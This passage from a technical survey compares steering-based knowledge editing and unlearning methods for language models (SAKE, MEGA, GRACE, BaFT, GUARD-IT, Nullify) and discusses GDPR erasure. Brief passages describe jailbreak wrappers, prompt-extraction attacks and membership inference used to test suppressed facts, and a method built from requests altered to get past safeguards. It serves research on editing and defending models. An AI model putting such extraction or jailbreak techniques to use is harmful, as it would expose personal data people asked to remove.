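They expect a trained classifier would separate the prompts better. With a distance test, though, each edit has its own map and threshold, so an editor can add or delete an edit without retraining anything. They tested SAKE on only one edit at a time. Two edits about Rapinoe, one to her sport and one to her team, might both pass the distance test on the same prompt, and the software would need some way to choose between them.

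### Steering many layers

MEGA, a method by Cao and colleagues, applies the same idea across a range of middle and late layers. For each layer, it collects source and target states at the last token and reduces them to 512 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. It then fits a transport map in that smaller space. When a SAKE-style gate opens, hooks apply the maps at every chosen layer.

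On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA's main gain over SAKE was on paraphrased prompts. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 93 percent of them with MEGA and 85 percent with SAKE. For Llama 2, the figures were 91 and 83 percent. Both methods scored close to 100 percent on direct prompts. Some of the gain may come from choosing MEGA's layers using the same 120 edits.

Steering several layers in a row could also push the state too far. The maps are meant for unedited source states, but after the first edit, the next layer receives a state that may already resemble the target. In the one-dimensional example, applying m once sends 12 to −2, and applying it again sends −2 to −9. MEGA evidently still produces the right word on CounterFact despite any overshooting, but tests of one short answer could miss damage to longer text.

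MEGA does less well on RippleEdits. The table shows Llama 2 7B's scores on 120 edits to popular subjects, chosen so that many included composition questions.

| Test | ROME | SAKE | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Two-step question | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Indirect description | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Other facts about the subject | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Nickname or other alias | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
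| Average | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

ROME (2022) has a higher average than either steering method and beats MEGA on everything except indirect descriptions. In GPT-2 XL, however, MEGA and SAKE both average 0.50 and ROME averages 0.40. These averages are based on few questions. Every steering score for indirect descriptions in GPT-2 XL is a multiple of 0.05, which suggests that only about 20 questions counted. MEGA's lead over SAKE on those descriptions, 0.45 to 0.35, would then be a difference of two questions.

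The same experiments raise doubts about the two-step test. One version of MEGA, which steered only MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, gave the new answer on 2 percent of direct prompts. It still passed 37.5 percent of two-step questions, more than the 28 percent that MEGA's main version passed. Since this version left the model almost unedited, a model can probably pass many of the questions without the edit. A score of 50 percent on two-step questions therefore doesn't mean that half the consequences followed from the new fact. Tables of two-step scores should include the unedited model's score.

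### Why the two papers disagree about SAKE

Llama 2 edited with SAKE answered 44 percent of two-step questions correctly in Scialanga and colleagues' experiments but 13 percent in Cao and colleagues' later ones. The gap is too large to be chance. A generally harder set of questions would not explain it either, because GPT-2 XL did better in the later experiments, with 60 percent correct against 50. The settings that the two papers list for Llama 2 are a better explanation.

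| Setting for Llama 2 on RippleEdits | Scialanga and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about consequences, per edit | About 50 | 10, each with four noisy copies |
| Constant λ added to the covariances | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Gate threshold | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Edits | 885 | 120 |

Scialanga and colleagues used ten prompts with noisy copies and a λ of 0.01 for GPT-2 XL, but changed both settings for Llama 2. Cao and colleagues appear to have used the GPT-2 XL values for both models, which would explain why only the Llama 2 score collapsed.

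Having fewer prompts about consequences would obviously make it harder to learn them. The effect of λ is less obvious. Along a single direction, if the source states have variance s and the target states have variance t, the map stretches differences by a factor of

√((t + λ) / (s + λ))

Suppose the source prompts don't vary at all in some direction and the target variance is 1. The map then scales that direction by about 1.7 when λ is 0.5 and by about 10 when λ is 0.01. With the smaller λ, if a new question differs slightly from the training prompts in that direction, the map multiplies the difference by ten and may produce a useless state. Two-step questions are more likely than paraphrases to differ in this way.

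SAKE also produced the new answer on only 47 percent of direct prompts in Cao and colleagues' Llama 2 test, compared with 98 percent on CounterFact. Many of the edits themselves had therefore failed, apart from any questions about their consequences. The lower threshold could have contributed by keeping the gate shut. Running SAKE on the same 120 edits with its original Llama 2 settings, then changing one setting at a time, would show which settings matter. Until someone does this, the 13 percent is weak evidence against the method, but it shows that SAKE needs careful tuning for each model.

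### New knowledge or a forced answer

Scialanga and colleagues describe the model as a transformer followed by an output matrix W, which turns the final state into a score for every word. Only W comes after the edit. With a constant shift v, the scores become

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

The second term is the same for every prompt that passes the gate. It raises the score for "tennis" and lowers the score for "soccer" by fixed amounts, and a programmer could adjust the scores directly without changing a hidden state. In this case, the edit forces the answer without changing anything that counts as knowledge.

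SAKE is more flexible because the term WAh depends on the prompt, so the map can learn a separate correction for "FIFA". But if the language model that wrote the training prompts included the governing-body question, a correct answer to that question is little evidence of reasoning.

The results on doubt prompts fit this account. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines edited models that output a new fact but return to the old one when given certain prompts. It traces the problem partly to attention heads in later layers, which bring the original fact back to the last token. ROME changes the computation before those heads act, so they can undo its edit. SAKE acts after them and can overwrite whatever they bring. We would expect forcing the answer this late to be robust, so SAKE's robustness is no reason to think that the model has stopped associating Rapinoe with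 soccer.

More of the model runs after MEGA's first edit, so later layers could in principle use the new answer. Consistent with this, the best two-step score in GPT-2 XL, 65 percent, came from a variant that steered the states at the ends of layers 15 to 40. However, that variant was the best of 32 configurations tested on the same small set of questions.

A more convincing experiment would leave one kind of consequence out of the training prompts. An editor could fit the map on questions about governing bodies and leagues, then ask what equipment Rapinoe uses. If the model answers "a racket" more often than it does after a constant shift, the map does more than reproduce the corrections it was trained on. But a forced answer might be enough for a customer-service chatbot that only needs to give one updated fact.

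### Storing a replacement state for each edit

The full matrix A in a SAKE map for Llama 2 7B has 16.8 million entries, so a thousand edits would need 16.8 billion numbers without compression, more than twice the model's parameter count. GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, stores far less. Each entry in its table contains a key, a replacement state and a radius, or about 8,200 numbers if the key and the replacement each have 4,096.

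To correct a mistake, GRACE stores a key and a replacement for a chosen layer's output. The key is the state that entered the layer when the model made the mistake. GRACE finds the replacement by running 100 steps of gradient descent on a vector to make the model give the corrected answer. In models like GPT-2, it replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt. For each later prompt, GRACE finds the key nearest to the state entering the layer. If that state is within the key's radius, GRACE passes the stored replacement to the next layer. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual.

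When an edit arrives close to an existing key, GRACE enlarges the existing radius if the two have the same answer and splits the space between them if they don't. Suppose an existing entry makes Rapinoe a tennis player, with a radius of 1, and someone adds an edit that makes the basketball player Sue Bird a golfer. If the two states are 0.8 apart, GRACE sets both radii to 0.4. Deleting an entry undoes its edit.

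Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written. For each inaccurate sentence, they edited GPT-2 XL to prefer the corresponding sentence from Wikipedia, making 1,392 edits in a row. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. It fell from 132.7 to 7.1 on the corrected sentences and stayed at about 16 on ordinary web text. After the same edits with ROME, perplexity was 103.8 on the corrected sentences and had nearly doubled on web text.

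GRACE needed 1,341 keys for these edits, so it stored almost every sentence separately. Each sentence also appeared in the context of a particular biography during editing. The test shows that replacing one state can make a long sentence likely, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL could use the corrected fact when asked about it in another way.

In question answering, GRACE made 1,000 edits to a small T5 model using only 137 keys. The edits were five wordings each of 200 questions, so many could share a key. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that larger initial radii covered more unseen wordings and kept the table small, but interfered more with other questions. SAKE's threshold involves the same trade-off.

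GRACE generalised much less well in a larger model. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to make 1,000 edits in sequence to Llama 2 7B. The edited model still answered 93 percent of the edited questions correctly and left all unrelated answers unchanged, but it answered only 8 percent of paraphrases correctly. They conclude that GRACE memorises queries without understanding them. A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that the radii were so small that the gate opened for little besides the original wording, which would produce both the perfect score on unrelated questions and the very low one on paraphrases.

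Even with a better radius, GRACE would edit each fact in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### One learned subspace for many edits

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, keeps a fixed number of parameters however many facts it has to change. It learns a small subspace and overwrites the part of the state that lies in it:

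Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Uh + c − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions of the subspace, as in the swaps between Paris and Tokyo. Those swaps took the new values from another prompt, whereas this method computes them from h itself, using a learned matrix U and vector c.

ReFT has no gate, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, prove that this causes a problem. They assume that every state h has a radius ε(h) within which small changes leave the fact it conveys intact. Suppose an edit moves the old state h₀ to a target t, and also moves every state within ε(h₀) of h₀, which would include the paraphrases, to within ε(t) of t. Now take an unrelated state u whose safe region just touches that of h₀. The edit pushes u out of its own safe region whenever

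ε(u) < ε(h₀) × (‖t − h₀‖ − ε(t) − ε(h₀)) / (ε(t) + 2ε(h₀))

If the edit moves h₀ by 10 and both ε(h₀) and ε(t) are 1, the right-hand side is 8/3, so any such neighbour with a radius below about 2.7 changes too. This happens because a linear rule cannot change abruptly, so if it moves all the paraphrases a long way, it also moves whatever lies just beyond them. The proof doesn't depend on the number of directions in the subspace, so it would also apply to SAKE's map without its gate.

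Their method, BaFT (basis-level representation fine-tuning), gives each direction rₖ its own weight between 0 and 1, computed from the current state:

Φ(h) = h + Σₖ wₖ(h) rₖ (uₖᵀh + cₖ − rₖᵀh)

BaFT is the same as ReFT when every weight is 1 and leaves the state unchanged when every weight is 0, so the weights act as soft gates. Where examples of unrelated facts are available, training lowers the weights on those examples and raises them on the edited facts. Another term in the loss keeps BaFT from using the same few directions for every edit.

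Each cell in the table gives the scores on edited questions, paraphrases and unrelated questions, in that order, after 1,000 consecutive edits on ZsRE. The figures come from Liu and colleagues, except those for GRACE on Llama 2, which come from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also developed WISE, which trains a copy of one MLP matrix and uses it only for prompts that seem to concern an edit. The WISE figures are for a reduced version of the method.

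| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.02 / 0.55 | 0.39 / 0.01 / 1.00 |
| WISE, reduced | 0.49 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.98 |
| ReFT | 0.58 / 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.65 |
| BaFT | 0.63 / 0.60 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.92 |

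ROME works well on single facts but destroys the model when applied a thousand times. *SCAN* (2026) explains that changing an MLP's weights by ΔW is equivalent to adding the vector ΔW·a to the residual stream, where a is the block's internal activation. After a thousand edits, many of them probably add small unwanted vectors on each prompt. GRACE avoids this by using one entry at a time, but in Llama 3 and Gemma it failed to learn most of the edits. Liu and colleagues suggest that more tuning might have helped.

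BaFT protects unrelated answers much better than ReFT does, with similar success on the edits themselves. Most of this protection comes from training on examples of unrelated facts. In a test with 100 edits to Llama 2, adding a separate weight for each direction to ReFT raised the score on unrelated questions only from 0.84 to 0.86, and training on the unrelated examples raised it to 0.98. A version with one shared weight for all directions scored 0.99 on those questions but only 0.67 on the edits, compared with 0.73 for BaFT. Separate weights thus mainly help keep the edits accurate despite the extra training.

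BaFT still lost more than a third of its 1,000 edits in Llama 2 and about half in the other two models. Its parameter count implies that it used 12 directions in each of four layers, so 1,000 facts shared 48 directions. The full version of WISE kept 77 percent of the edits in Llama 2, with over 70 times as many trained parameters as BaFT. GRACE's table has no such limit, but *HoReN* (2026) notes that the table keeps growing as edits arrive.

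A compromise is to give each group of similar edits its own small subspace, as *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) does. Its method also trains each edit to work throughout a region around the original state. Plain ReFT learns from the exact state that one wording produces, so the edit may fail on a paraphrase that produces a slightly different state.

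## Suppressing what a model says about a person

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data or correct inaccurate data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, reported in February 2026 that erasure is one of the GDPR rights people exercise most often.

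When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint with Norway's regulator, invoking the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The organisation asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. In November 2026, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority.

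ChatGPT no longer repeats the story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's internet access, so the model may be drawing on better information with its weights unchanged. In 2024, noyb had complained about a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct such data.

*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, guidance from the French regulator CNIL, applies these rights to trained models as well as training data, unless a model counts as anonymous. It accepts that the rights are unusually hard to apply to models and calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions". According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a company can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate,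 the company must filter the system's output, preferably with general rules against producing personal data rather than a blacklist.

European rules on this are still developing. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) was open for public comment until 30 October 2026. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), Privacy World's commentary on the draft, argues that a company cannot remove one person's data from a trained model and can only filter its output. Activation steering falls between retraining and filtering because it changes the model's computation but not its weights.

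Holmen's case differs from those that unlearning researchers usually study because ChatGPT seems to have made up the murders, so there is probably no training document to unlearn. An editor could try to suppress the false story, but the model might then generate another one.

### Refusing, evading and inventing

When a model stops giving the true answer to a question about someone, it can refuse, answer vaguely or make something up. Turani and colleagues asked models they had edited with GUARD-IT about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's fictional authors, whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The 1-billion-parameter Llama answered vaguely that his parents' work had shaped "his worldview". The 3-billion-parameter model said his father was a chef and his mother a florist. The edit failed on the 8-billion-parameter model, which gave both occupations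 correctly.

TOFU doesn't penalize the invented chef, because a model that had never seen the data would also have to guess. But an invented fact about a real person's parents is a new inaccuracy, and the GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to it too. So an edit could score well on TOFU and still give someone like Holmen grounds for a second complaint.

Refusals avoid this problem, but if a model refuses only when asked about certain people, an outsider can work out who requested removal. A vague answer is less prone to both problems, as long as the model stays vague when the user asks for details.

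### How GUARD-IT works

GUARD-IT needs a forget set, a retain set and preparation that took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the model and the data.

1. A small sentence encoder, separate from the language model, turns each text in the forget set into a vector. A clustering algorithm then groups similar texts.
2. The language model reads the same texts, and GUARD-IT averages its hidden states at one layer over each cluster. It also computes one average, r, for the whole retain set.
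3. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns that into a vector too. The gate opens for every cluster whose centre has a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 to the question. If there is no such cluster, the model runs unmodified.
4. GUARD-IT averages the hidden-state vectors of the open clusters to get p, and removes the part that p shares with the retain set:

v = p − (p·r / |r|²) r

5. It rescales v to the typical length of a hidden state, which gives v̂. It then subtracts a fraction α of v̂ from each hidden state and restores the original length:

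h′ = (h − αv̂) × |h| / |h − αv̂|

Suppose p is (4, 3) and r is (0, 2). Removing the part of p that lies along r leaves v = (4, 0). If a typical hidden state has length 5, scaling v to that length gives v̂ = (5, 0). Now take a hidden state h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and a strength of 0.2. Subtracting 0.2v̂ = (1, 0) from h gives (2, 4), which has length 4.47. Rescaling this to length 5 gives about (2.24, 4.47). The edit has rotated the state by about 10 degrees.

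The rotation keeps the length constant because changing it can disturb the layers above. Step 4 similarly avoids subtracting what texts about a forgotten author share with texts about other authors. The shared part includes whatever the model uses to write fluent English, so subtracting it would damage the output. In Turani and colleagues' tests, leaving the shared part in made almost no difference to forgetting or utility, but the two smaller models lost fluency at lower strengths.

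### What GUARD-IT achieves on TOFU

The table shows results for the two smaller Llama models. A higher memorisation score means more forgetting. "Reference" is a model that never trained on the forgotten authors.

| Model and forget set | Utility, before → after | Memorisation score, before → after | Reference | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 2 authors (1%) | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
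| Llama 1B, 10 authors (5%) | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.0014 |
| Llama 3B, 2 authors (1%) | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.02 → 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3B, 10 authors (5%) | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.04 → 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.0043 |

In all three Llama models, utility stayed within 0.01 of the original, mostly because the gate opened on only about 1 percent of unrelated questions. When Turani and colleagues applied one vector to every prompt, the 1B model's utility fell to 0.00 on both forget sets, and the 3B model's fell to 0.52 and 0.54. This test also merged the clusters into a single direction, but with only two forgotten authors, merging is unlikely to have had much effect, so removing the gate probably caused most of the drop.

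The edited models pass the forget-quality test easily with two authors and fail it with ten, but the 1B results don't suggest that GUARD-IT works worse with more people. The edited 1B model's memorisation score is closer to the reference with ten authors (0.63 against 0.65) than with two (0.68 against 0.62). The test is stricter on the larger forget set, and the edited model probably differed from the reference in both cases.

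The gate also failed to open for some questions about the forgotten authors. On the 5 percent set, it opened for 86 percent, and the unmodified model answered the rest, about one in seven. Turani and colleagues then wrapped each question in seven kinds of jailbreak, such as a claim to be the system administrator. The gate opened for 74 percent of these. But the jailbreaks contained the original question word for word, so they mainly tested whether added text stops the gate from opening.

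In a separate test, paraphrased questions gave the same results as the originals. So did a gate based on BM25, a search formula that counts matching words and doesn't account for meaning. The gate may therefore detect little more than a name and a topic. If so, it could miss a question that identifies Rapinoe only as the author of *One Life*, much as an edit at her name does.

GUARD-IT also leaves traces, so it would not satisfy someone who wants to hide that a company ever held their data. Membership inference attacks try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Before the edit, five such attacks separated the forgotten texts from unseen ones almost perfectly. Afterwards, four of them gave the forgotten texts lower familiarity scores than the unseen ones. An attacker who knows about the edit can reverse the scores and, given one forgotten text and one unseen text, pick out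 the forgotten one about 75 percent of the time.

### Was refusal given a fair test?

The refusal instruction that scored so poorly on forget quality used the same gate as GUARD-IT and replaced only the rotation. In the 1B model with two forgotten authors, its memorisation score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. Turani and colleagues interpret this gap as the difference between a guardrail and unlearning.

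However, the instruction doesn't seem to have produced many refusals. The model's replies scored 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the true answer's wording appears in the same order. A one-line refusal would score close to 0, and the unedited model scored between 0.86 and 0.90. So the small model, which had been trained on these questions, probably kept answering most of them. With the rotation, the score was 0.50.

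A stronger baseline would replace the reply with a fixed sentence whenever the gate opens. Turani and colleagues cite earlier work in which output filters did as well on TOFU as fine-tuning when researchers scored only the generated answers. Such a filter would still fail the forget-quality test, as any refusal would.

### Nullify

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, do without a separate gate. For each edited layer they compute one matrix, M, that should produce a correction on questions about the forgotten people and almost none on other prompts. If h* is the hidden state at the last token of the user's prompt, the edit to every token of that prompt is

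h → h + αMh*, where M = ΔP

In Llama 2 7B, the edit changes the model's internal representations of the prompt at ten layers between 8 and 19. The model then writes its answer without further edits, although each new word still depends on the altered representations.

The correction comes from running the model on each forget question twice, once with the memorised answer added and once with a phrase like "I don't know". The average difference between the two sets of final states is a vector r, which points from not knowing towards answering. Since α is negative, the edit moves the model's states towards not knowing.

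P is a projection that removes the directions most used by the prompts whose answers should stay the same. Δ then converts whatever remains of a forget prompt into r. If the columns of H are the states of the forget prompts and every column of R is r, Δ minimises

|ΔPH − R|² + λ|ΔP|²

where the second term keeps the correction from growing too large. The solution has a closed formula, so Nullify involves no training.

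Suppose, for example, that hidden states consist of two numbers and that every kept prompt has a state of the form (x, 0). P then sets the first number to 0 and keeps the second. A forget prompt at (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which Δ turns into the full correction r if we ignore the λ term. A kept prompt at (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and gets no correction. But a new prompt at (5, 1), which was in neither set, becomes (0, 1) and gets a quarter of the full correction, whatever it is about.

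In a real model, thousands of kept prompts use nearly every direction at least a little. Nullify therefore keeps the 75 percent of directions that they use least, so the correction on kept prompts is small rather than zero. If the columns of Hₖ are the states of the kept prompts, the squared lengths of those states after multiplication by P add up to the sum of the smallest 75 percent of the eigenvalues of HₖHₖᵀ. This bound doesn't cover other prompts, and an unseen prompt is safe only if its state lies mostly in directions that the kept prompts already use.

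Even responses to the kept prompts changed somewhat. After Llama 2 had forgotten ten authors, the probability it assigned to correct answers about the other authors fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Overall utility stayed at 0.62 because slightly better scores on real authors and world facts offset this loss. In Qwen3-8B, with twenty forgotten authors, the ROUGE-L score for the other authors fell from about 1.0 to 0.80.

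*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already used almost the same construction in models that accept images. It steers them towards refusal, using the difference between harmful requests that the model refuses and altered versions that get past its safeguards. Here too, a null-space projection is meant to protect unrelated prompts.

### How much Nullify forgets

Nullify's forget quality on TOFU was 0.96 with ten forgotten authors and 0.58 with twenty, far above the 0.05 needed to pass. GUARD-IT scored 0.0014 with ten, but it was tested on different models, which can change the score greatly. For example, SimNPO, a method that changes the weights, scored 0.99 with ten authors on Llama 2 7B in the figures that Zhai and colleagues quote, and below 0.00001 on both smaller Llama models in Turani and colleagues' tests.

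Two experiments by Zhai and colleagues help explain the high score. When they replaced r with a random vector of the same length, forget quality fell to 0.47, which still passes comfortably. Moving the representations of forget prompts in almost any direction seems to be enough, as long as those of other prompts stay in place. When they instead removed the projection P, no strength made the model forget the authors while preserving its utility. At the best strength, forget quality was 0.27 and utility had dropped to 0.36.

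They also chose the strength, the share of directions to keep, and λ based on forget quality for the same ten authors. Raising λ from 10 to 30 lowers forget quality from 0.96 to 0.55, and keeping 60 percent of directions instead of 75 lowers it to 0.39. Nearby settings still pass, so the pass looks fairly robust, but 0.96 is a best case.

Zhai and colleagues tested whether the model still gave true answers, using ordinary questions, reworded questions and about 11,200 prompts designed to extract forgotten answers. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained a true answer.

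| Type of prompt | Original model | With Nullify | Never trained on the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.5 | 25.3 | 8.5 |
| Paraphrased question | 47.8 | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Fill in the blank | 35.8 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Attack that dictates how the reply begins | 63.3 | 22.2 | 8.7 |
| Attack that begins with worked examples | 38.8 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Average over six kinds of attack | 39.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

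The averages in the last row are identical only because Nullify leaks more than the reference on some attacks and less on others. On plain questions, the edited model still gave a true answer a quarter of the time, three times as often as a model that had never seen the data. A model can evidently pass a statistical test of forget quality and still leak a lot.

When the suppression works, the model gives replies like "This information is not provided in the given text", even though nobody gave it a text. These replies are odd but contain nothing false about the person.

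### Why steering failed to unlearn elsewhere

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond forgetting* that steering a model during a run "fails to achieve unlearning". They tested Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Successful unlearning would lower accuracy on WMDP but not on MMLU. As they increased the steering strength, either both scores stayed the same or both fell.

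The vector they added represented truthfulness, not hazardous knowledge. They built it by training a classifier to separate true answers from false ones, and it did change how truthfully the models answered. They describe no gate to limit which prompts the vector acts on, and a vector that acts identically on every prompt has no obvious way to lower one score without lowering the other.

Turani and colleagues tested the same Zephyr model on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using a gate and steering directions computed from the text the model was meant to forget. Accuracy there fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.9 to 58.1. Steering can therefore suppress this kind of knowledge in this model, and the negative result applies to steering with a general concept vector and no gate.

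Of the two differences, the gate looks more important. Dang and colleagues also trained Zephyr's weights to move its states along the same truthfulness vector, but only on hazardous text, with a penalty for moving them on other text. WMDP accuracy then fell from 54.4 to 28.2 percent and MMLU from 58.4 to 54.9. A random vector worked about as well, so the truthfulness vector was good enough once the model had learned where to apply it. Similarly, Nullify succeeded with a random direction, and the 1B Llama collapsed when GUARD-IT had the right directions but no gate. Nobody has yet tested this directly by adding a gate to the truthfulness vector and changing nothing else.

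LUNAR, a method from 2025, has had mixed results too. It trains a small projection that moves prompts about the material to be forgotten towards states in which the model declines to answer. Zhai and colleagues tested it on authors from the TOFU benchmark. With ten authors to forget, its forget quality was 0.87, but the model's utility fell from 0.62 to 0.59. With twenty, utility fell to 0.55. On a benchmark of news articles, an outsider could detect the forgotten text as easily as before.

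*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) tested LUNAR on two models that answer questions about pictures of fictitious people. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on the people to forget fell from 75 to 20 percent, but accuracy on everyone else also fell, from 67 to 17 percent, because the model had learned to refuse questions about people in general. In Idefics3, LUNAR changed almost nothing. Both papers proposed rival methods, so LUNAR may do better with more careful tuning.

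### Many people, one direction

A company that honours one erasure request will have to honour others, perhaps thousands. Orsingher and colleagues argue that steering with an averaged direction can't scale to that many requests, because the average over many people approaches the average over everyone.

The average state for person i can be written as g + dᵢ, where g is common to everybody and dᵢ is specific to that person. Averaging over n people leaves g unchanged, but if the dᵢ are independent and about equally long, their average is shorter by a factor of √n. A tenth of the length remains with 100 people, and a hundredth with 10,000. GUARD-IT rescales the vector, which restores the length but not the information. The cosine between the averaged direction and any one person's dᵢ is also only about 1/√n, so a push along that direction barely affects what is specific to that person.

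GUARD-IT avoids the worst of this problem by clustering. For the ten authors in the 5 percent set, the algorithm produced ten clusters, so each author could have a nearly separate direction. Turani and colleagues also split those authors' data into ten requests and added them one at a time. The combined score for forgetting and utility was as good after ten requests as after six. But ten authors is a small number, and with thousands of clusters, more questions about other people would fall near one by chance, so the gate would open more often when it shouldn't.

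Averaging is less of a problem for Nullify because r is meant to represent answering in general, not any particular person. The matrix M, however, has to tell people apart, and it can only use directions that the kept prompts leave mostly free. As the lists of forgotten and kept people grow, less of each forget prompt will remain after the projection, and corrections will spill over onto other people. Zhai and colleagues tested no more than twenty authors, so neither estimate has been tested on a realistic number of people.

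Orsingher and colleagues point out that some groups of people ask for erasure more often than others, and the average then includes whatever the group has in common. In one experiment, they used steering vectors to train a model to forget half of the fictitious right-wing men in their data. Afterwards, the model's guesses about the political views of people it had not been trained on differed by 23 points depending on whether they were men. Removing the components most typical of the forgotten group reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

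### What stays in the weights

Steering deletes nothing from the model, and Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has access to the weights or removes the stored vectors gets the original model back. GUARD-IT and Nullify are therefore useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but not to one that publishes the weights. However, a company can withdraw a mistaken edit, and rounding the weights to save memory doesn't bring back the suppressed answers, although it sometimes does after unlearning by fine-tuning.

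The company has to protect the stored vectors, because they come from the personal data that someone wanted removed. GUARD-IT's gate also needs a description of each forgotten topic, so in effect it works from a list of what to suppress. This is close to the blacklists that the CNIL would like companies to avoid. Zhai and colleagues warn that someone could use such a system to hide information about public figures, and recommend that operators disclose what kinds of content they suppress.

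Orsingher and colleagues think temporary suppression goes against the purpose of the right to erasure, so they steer the model during training to change its weights permanently. Their method lowered the share of correct answers about the right-wing men from 75 to 35 percent. A model retrained without the data got 17 percent right, so the permanent removal was also incomplete.

### Fictional authors and famous people

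Almost all the evidence about suppressing facts about people comes from tests on fictional people. In the TOFU benchmark, researchers have every sentence that mentions an author because they trained the model on those facts shortly before trying to make it forget them. The model's knowledge is also shallow and partly tied to the wording of the facts. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the model before any suppression gave true answers to 97.5 percent of the questions in their usual form, but to only 47.8 percent when they were reworded.

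Rapinoe's sport appears in thousands of documents and in many kinds of sentence, and nobody can collect them all into a forget set. On the news part of MUSE, a model never trained on the articles to be forgotten still scored 33 on questions about their contents, probably because other articles covered the same events. A model edited with GUARD-IT scored 0.7, so the edit suppressed much more than leaving the articles out of training would have. That may suit a person who wants the model to say nothing about them, but it harms everyone else who asks about the same news.

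Famous people are also hard to separate from related topics. Turani and colleagues expect the material to forget in a typical privacy request to differ clearly in topic from what users normally ask. That seems right for a private citizen with an unusual name. But for Rapinoe, the gate would have to open on "Who scored the first goal of the 2019 Women's World Cup final?", which doesn't mention her, and stay shut on almost identical questions about her teammates. RWKU, the benchmark built on 200 famous people, could be used to measure how often the gate gets this right, but neither Turani and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues used it.

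## Editing entity-recognition and other sparse features

GUARD-IT and Nullify compute their directions from texts about the people a model should forget. An editor can instead pick a direction from a dictionary already extracted from the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some directions in these dictionaries separate names the model recognises from names it doesn't, and adding one to a hidden state can make the model decline to discuss a famous athlete. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge by turning such directions down, but the first results were poor.

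### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b′

Each dⱼ is the direction of one feature, and aⱼ is that feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present in h. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most features are inactive. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, save its hidden states at one layer, and adjust E, b, b′ and the directions to minimise

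|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term of the training loss penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises feature activation, so the SAE learns to describe each state with few features. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used an SAE with about 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. About 59 of those features are active on a typical token.

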